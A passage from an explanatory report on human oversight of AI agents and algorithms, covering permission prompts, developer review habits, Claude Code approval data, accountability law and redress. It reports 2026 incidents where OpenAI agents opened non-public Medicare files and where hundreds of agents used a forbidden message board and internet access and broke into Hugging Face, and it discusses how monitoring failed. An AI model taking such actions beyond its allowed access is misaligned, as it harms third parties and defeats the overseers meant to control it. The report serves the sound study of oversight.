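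Supervision is harder when several agents work at once. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings from METR, a research institute that investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. One person spending 20 seconds on each item would need about 390 hours to read them all, and might still miss the danger. OpenAI found that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into an attack that isn't apparent from assessing each weakness separately.

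### The available controls and their costs

A permission prompt is a message asking the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. It is a form of approval, while watching an agent and interrupting it is supervision. The table compares these with the other main controls.

| Control | Attention it takes | Delay it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | A decision every few seconds or minutes | The agent waits for each answer |
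| Limits on files, tools and network access | Careful work beforehand, and updates as tasks change | The agent stops if it needs something outside the limits |
| Live interruption | Someone has to watch, or respond to alerts | None until she steps in, then perhaps a restart |
| Logs read afterwards | Hours of reading, unless software filters them | None, but the harm may already have happened |
| Suspending a model or a training run | Managers and engineers have to investigate | Days or weeks of lost work |

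If the hospital's agent takes 200 actions and the user spends ten seconds on each prompt, she loses about 33 minutes, during which she can't concentrate on anything else. Limits on scope would take less of her time during the task. For example, the hospital could give the agent a copy of the database with invented patients in place of real ones, which would make the leak harmless. But if the system is slow only with real records, the agent won't find the cause.

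### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day. The researchers recruited twelve of the 17 from their own company, Microsoft, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

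Participants did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. Participants also drafted plans with the agent and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

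The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to look at its written reasoning. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the code changes and running tests. One developer approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use in earnest. Asking the agent to fix a mistake created more work because it might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

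To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, although several had seen agents depart from their instructions.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the agent wrote the tests too, the code and the tests may share the same misunderstanding.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and diagrams for anything odd, which can miss a small but serious change.
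- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

One developer also gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but both agents may make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That view is reasonable where a developer can quickly reverse a bad change, but less so for software that controls a drone. The study can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not count mistakes. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary than it would be for an agent that works alone for hours.

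### How often users approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure published by Anthropic and relayed in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic is describing its own product, and nobody outside the company can check the underlying data. Like a low override rate, this figure doesn't show whether users check the prompts before approving them.

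The product asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

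Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that the interruptions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since cautious users could have given up earlier.

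Data from Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, suggest that people are less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in the most complex ones. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude estimated these percentages, and customers may review actions in ways that Anthropic can't see.

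Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps a user who isn't watching, but only when the software detects that it needs help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

### The Medicare files

The incidents of 2026 show how long it can take people to notice what an agent has done. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

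OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks later, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, Australian time, it emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

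The logs eventually revealed the access, but by then there was no running task to stop. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's monitoring had not caught the agent either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

About four weeks of the delay came after OpenAI had recorded the incident, so better detection would not have eliminated those weeks. Companies could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

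### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, people saw warning signs before the intrusion began. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The chronology below comes mainly from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the technical report.

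| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity | Nothing, because on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after an internal service failed | They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and evaluations then resumed |
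| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Nothing yet |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | The active runs of the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face | The evaluation as a whole, which they blocked from running |
| 23–29 July | Staff continued the investigation | The family of models involved, including one version that they found only on 29 July |

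OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI took about nine days to connect them to the intrusion. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had detected part of the problem in May, but the managers who handled the July failure did not know about the message board. The staff who saw the June alert could have stopped the evaluation but chose not to. A faster stop button would not have helped on either occasion, because the failures were in understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

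OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have protected Hugging Face only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had already dismissed one alert.

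### Pausing a model or a training run

A company can override an agent more broadly by suspending the model behind it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion, and of models derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

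OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved staff from other work to security and safety. A pause like this also stops a lot of harmless work, which gives staff a reason to let a run continue when an alert is ambiguous, as they did in June.

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. After the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means some unnecessary pauses. The process still depends on a person responding, and agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

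A training run is relatively easy to stop because nobody outside the company depends on it. Suspending a deployed model could leave a hospital without the agent that handles its appointments, or soldiers without a tool they are using. Under the American memorandum of June 2026, a developer that found a dangerous fault in the soldiers' tool might need the government's cooperation to withdraw it. Customers therefore need a fallback before they rely on an agent.

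### Approving actions or approving boundaries

Requiring a person to approve each action lets them refuse it before it happens. This safeguard doesn't depend on the agent following its plan, which helps if someone has hidden malicious instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The user may have approved a sensible plan, and only the next action shows that the agent has abandoned it.

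But frequent prompts can train people to agree out of habit, through the learned carelessness described earlier. The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's automatic mode, in which software makes most of these decisions, although he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. The risk of habitual agreement fits the findings of experiments on automation bias, but Anthropic's approval figures don't prove it because they don't show how many approved actions were harmful.

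A user who approves a plan and a set of boundaries, rather than each action, makes fewer decisions and has more time for each. The developers in the Microsoft study already worked this way. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It also has a commercial interest in that view, since an agent that needs constant attention is less useful to customers.

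The Medicare case shows why approving only the plan is a weak safeguard. Researching medical spending is an ordinary task, so a user who read that description would have had no reason to refuse it. Only a boundary that the agent could not change, such as a list of permitted websites, could have provided protection. The boundaries in OpenAI's evaluations failed, so someone also has to watch for attempts to cross a boundary.

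A system can combine the two approaches by letting the agent work freely within narrow limits and asking a person about anything outside them. In a hypothetical example, a user who gets a prompt for every action catches 40% of the harmful ones, because her attention fades. If software shows her only the unusual actions, she catches 80% of the harmful ones she sees. Showing her only the unusual actions is safer as long as they include more than half of the harmful ones.

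Irreversible actions are an obvious choice for these prompts. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would produce one or two prompts, and the user could spend several minutes on each. But software may class opening a file as reversible because it changes nothing on the computer, even though nobody can undo the disclosure of its contents. The prompts should also cover access to confidential data and any use of a password that the user didn't supply for the task.

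An organisation can test such an arrangement with the planted errors and timed drills described earlier. For an agent, the planted errors would be forbidden but harmless requests mixed in with the prompts, and some drills should take place at night or at weekends.

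## Keeping records, assigning responsibility and giving redress

OpenAI could work out how its agent had opened Medicare's files only because it had kept logs of past runs. Anyone investigating a wrongful arrest or a mistaken strike needs a similar record of what the human reviewer saw and did. Without it, they can't easily tell whether the reviewer was careless, misled or ignored, or who should therefore answer for the harm.

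### What a decision record should hold

Suppose a man disputes his arrest for a shop theft. The software picked his custody photograph, an officer confirmed the match, and his employer's records later showed he was at work during the theft. A file containing only "match confirmed" would be little help. The table shows a fuller record of this invented case.

| Field | Entry | What it lets a later reviewer check |
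|---|---|---|
| Input and its age | Shop camera still from 14 March, one eye in shadow, searched on 3 April; custody photograph from 2017 | Whether the images were good and recent enough to compare |
| System version | Version 5.2, threshold 0.60, database copy of 2 April | Whether the same search gives the same result again |
| Output | Ten candidates, with this man first at 0.71 and another man second at 0.70 | How close the alternatives were |
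| What the officer saw | The first candidate beside the still, labelled "possible match"; the other nine behind a tab she did not open | Whether the screen steered her |
| Time spent | 14 seconds | Whether she could have made a real comparison |
| Action taken | Accepted the match and sent his name to the investigator | What her decision set in motion |
| Reason | "Same jaw and hairline" | Whether she relied on anything except the resemblance |

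The officer looked at one candidate for 14 seconds, which is hard to defend. But somebody else designed a screen that hid a nearly identical score, and somebody wrote a procedure that let a match lead to an arrest before anyone had checked where the man was. If the record held only the officer's name and her decision, she would appear solely responsible.

The software should record the times and screens automatically, and the officer should write her reason before anyone knows the outcome. Her reason is still weaker evidence than the automatic records, because people tend to write what sounds acceptable. The 14 seconds show only that the screen was open. The force should ask for a reason when she accepts a match as well as when she rejects one, because otherwise accepting will always be less work. If there are too many matches for that, it could ask for reasons whenever police stop or arrest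 someone, and for a random sample of the rest.

Good records intrude on privacy, since this one includes pictures of nine other people who had nothing to do with the theft. The force could store reference numbers instead of the pictures and restrict who can look them up. Deleting the record early would protect the nine people better, but it might destroy the arrested man's best evidence.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

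In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the way blame can settle on the officer in that example. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had limited control over, and so protects the system and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline. The operators' decision made the accident worse, but they made it with wrong information, and managers had kept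 the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage in the pipes.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and that it supervised its drivers poorly. The driver was at fault, but she received the entire criminal penalty despite these failings at Uber.

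Whether a reviewer is at fault depends partly on why she followed the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, consider when automation bias amounts to negligence by the operator and when it is misplaced trust. An officer who skips a check she had time for looks negligent, but one whose trainers told her the software was "100% effective", as some London officers heard in 2018, is harder to blame. An investigator would need the training materials as well as the decision record to tell these cases apart.

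### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

In a responsibility gap, a system does serious harm but no person meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and that a machine which keeps learning may behave in ways neither its makers nor its users could have predicted.

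Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives the example of a weapon that adapts to new data on the battlefield and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. The commander authorised a weapon that had passed its tests, and the operator only activated it. The developer and the engineers who trained its model had never seen the data it adapted to, and the certifying authority had approved it before its behaviour changed. Each contributed to the mistake, but each can claim to have lacked the knowledge or control that blame requires.

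The people involved may also feel less responsible than they are. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves from what they do with it. She also cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. This suggestion conflicts with rules that require a second reviewer. An organisation can reduce the conflict by having each reviewer record a separate judgement under their own name.

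The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that organisations can assign duties in advance. The commander could have a duty to read the test results and limit where and for how long the weapon operates. The buyer could have to test it in similar conditions and forbid any learning while it is in service. The developer would have to disclose known failures, and the certifier would have to withdraw approval whenever the weapon's behaviour changed. Nobody could have predicted the particular mistake, but the person who chose to field such an unpredictable weapon can answer for that choice.

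Assigning duties in advance solves only part of the problem. Criminal law usually requires intention or knowledge, but a commander who breached one of these duties may only have been careless. The weapon could also kill a family even if everyone did their duty. A rule making the state pay regardless of fault would compensate the survivors, but it would not satisfy someone who believes a person should answer for the deaths. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) similarly describes the accountability gap as one in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide.

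So far, secrecy has been a more common obstacle to assigning responsibility than unpredictable machines. Ordinary failures, such as an outdated database entry, led to the Minab strike, and the main reason outsiders can't tell who was responsible for them is that the Pentagon has not released its inquiry.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The strongest criticism of human oversight as a policy comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as spotting a system's errors, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them. Green adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

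Green argues that better training and explanations would not be enough because their benefits are too unreliable. He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval.

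Imperfect review is still better than none if an agency will use the system in any case and its reviewers catch enough errors to outweigh the ones they add. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode 43% of the investigations that their tool wrongly marked as mandatory. Without them, every one of those families might have faced an investigation.

The argument is less convincing when an agency gets permission to use the system because it promised human review. Suppose officers wrongly stop 20 people a year without software, 100 with software alone, and 60 with software and a reviewer. The reviewer prevents 40 wrongful stops. But if the city council approved the software only because a person would check it, relying on review has added 40 wrongful stops compared with the old procedure. Green's comparison with the old procedure is the relevant one before a purchase, while his critics'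 comparison with unreviewed software becomes relevant afterwards.

His proposal has drawbacks too. A heavy burden of proof could keep out a system that would have done less harm than the old procedure, since human decisions can be biased and nobody had to justify them in the same way. Elected bodies can also approve a bad system, and an army can't put a secret targeting aid to a public vote. The demand for evidence seems more robust than the demand for a vote, because an independent inspector with security clearance could check reviewers' test results even where the public can't.

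### Whether accountability changes behaviour

Reviewers who expect to answer for their decisions might check more carefully. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the first experiments on this, which used a simple flight simulation. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave them instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

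Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. The aid still raised their overall share of correct responses from about 84% to 89%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then told participants in a similar simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, had no such effect. A police force that assesses its reviewers by how many alerts they clear per hour may therefore get none of the benefit.

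The result did not clearly hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots and found that making them accountable in the experiment made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Pilots answer to their airline and the regulator every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

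*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, the one from 2000 and another from 2017, both with positive results. In Wilkins' own experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with a computer. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify themselves. This is weak evidence about accountability, because people may try less hard at a game when they think nobody is recording it.

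Wilkins also summarises research on decisions made without automation, in which accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided. This supports telling reviewers in advance that someone will examine a sample of their records. Many psychologists also prefer to hold people accountable for how they decided rather than for the result, because fear of a bad result can make thinking worse. If an analyst never learns what was on the lorry, how they decided may be all that anyone can judge.

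Accountability could backfire if a reviewer expects more trouble for overriding the software than for following it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested part of this worry in survey experiments about judges and did not find the expected pattern of public blame. But a reviewer may fear her supervisor more than the public, and the surveys did not measure that. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is directly testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's reliance on it, but it concerns sales forecasts and is due to run until December 2027.

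### Logs, assessments and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of the records an investigator would need. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. In the shop-theft example, the log would preserve the still and the officer's name. It might not preserve the second candidate's score, what was on her screen, how long she looked or why she accepted the match. A log with only the minimum contents could therefore make her look like the only person responsible.

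Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for police work, where an arrest can come long after a search.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who it could harm and how, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This resembles Green's first stage, but the deployer only has to describe the oversight, not show that it works. The deployer must notify a regulator of the results, but no one outside has to approve the assessment.

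Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The arrested man could learn that software had picked him and that police had relied on the match, but the article gives him no right to the full log.

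The security exceptions weaken these protections for the people who may need them most:

- None of the three articles covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, for example to protect an investigation.
- Police, migration and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.
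- A regulator can exempt a deployer from reporting its rights assessment when it authorises urgent use for exceptional reasons such as public security.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a suspect could use an explanation to avoid arrest. That reason mostly disappears once the investigation is over, so disclosure at that point could protect both interests. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties in Articles 12 and 27, among others, to December 2027 for the uses it lists. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

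### Bridges v South Wales Police

Courts have already given some redress under older laws. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for scanning faces in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. He objected to the scanning itself, since the software had not wrongly matched him and officers had not stopped him.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, for three reasons. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his privacy had no adequate legal basis. Its data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the legal basis was adequate. The force had also never taken the reasonable steps its equality duty required to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

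The force had pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that this did not satisfy the equality duty, partly because people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces. The ruling is close to Green's argument, since having a reviewer did not excuse the force from examining the system.

The ruling did not ban the technology. The court accepted that the benefits of the deployments had outweighed their small effect on Bridges, and it granted a declaration rather than compensation. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and resumed live scanning. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory published its tests of the software in 2023. The case led to clearer rules and better evidence about the software,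 but not to a published measure of how many errors officers catch.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. In March 2019 a state police analyst had searched for matches to a face in the shop's blurry video, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a set of photographs.

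The arrest came about ten months after the search, so a force that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them by then. Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The work was poor, but his explanation leaves out whoever let a face search and a photo line-up lead to an arrest warrant. Green cites the case as an example of blame shifting towards the people who use an algorithm.

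Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 plus legal fees. The settlement also changed the department's rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put someone in a line-up because of a face search alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
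- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Enforcement matters because Detroit had already tightened its policy when its officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. The line-up rule addresses the way a witness can repeat the software's mistake. But the agreement binds only one department, and Williams waited more than four years for it.

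### Redress for civilians harmed by military systems

A civilian injured by a foreign military has far fewer options than Williams had. International law requires a state to make reparation for violations of the law of war, but generally gives the injured person no court in which to claim it. Her own country's courts usually can't hear a claim against another state over its military operations. If she was injured in a lawful attack that went wrong, the state may owe her nothing.

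American law offers little more. The Foreign Claims Act allows compensation for a road accident caused by a military lorry, but not for harm from combat. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over military decisions, and legal defences for government contractors make it difficult to sue the company that built the system. The Pentagon can make voluntary condolence payments, for which Congress authorised up to $3 million a year from 2020. The military doesn't admit fault by paying, and claimants can't appeal to a court if it refuses. It rejected the claim of Barakat, the Syrian who lost an arm in the attack at Barisha.

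In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown why the compound was a military target. The claimants could sue in Dutch courts because the defendant was the Dutch state. The ruling concerned ordinary bombing, but a state that relied on software to select a target would also have to show why it was a military target. That might be harder if the state had kept only the software's recommendation and a commander's approval.

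Governments set up an international register in The Hague in 2023 for claims from the war in Ukraine, and it has accepted claims for deaths, injuries and damage since April 2024. Civilians hurt by Russian drones can apply whether or not a person was controlling the drone. The register doesn't pay claims, so compensation depends on a separate claims commission and on finding the money.

None of these routes was designed for AI. Survivors often can't learn whether software helped to select the target, which is one reason to base compensation on the harm and the attack rather than on proof that an algorithm failed. An army could accept claims supported by photographs, hospital records and satellite images, and keep its decision records for an independent investigator with security clearance to examine. This would protect secret material without requiring survivors to prove facts that only the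 army knows.
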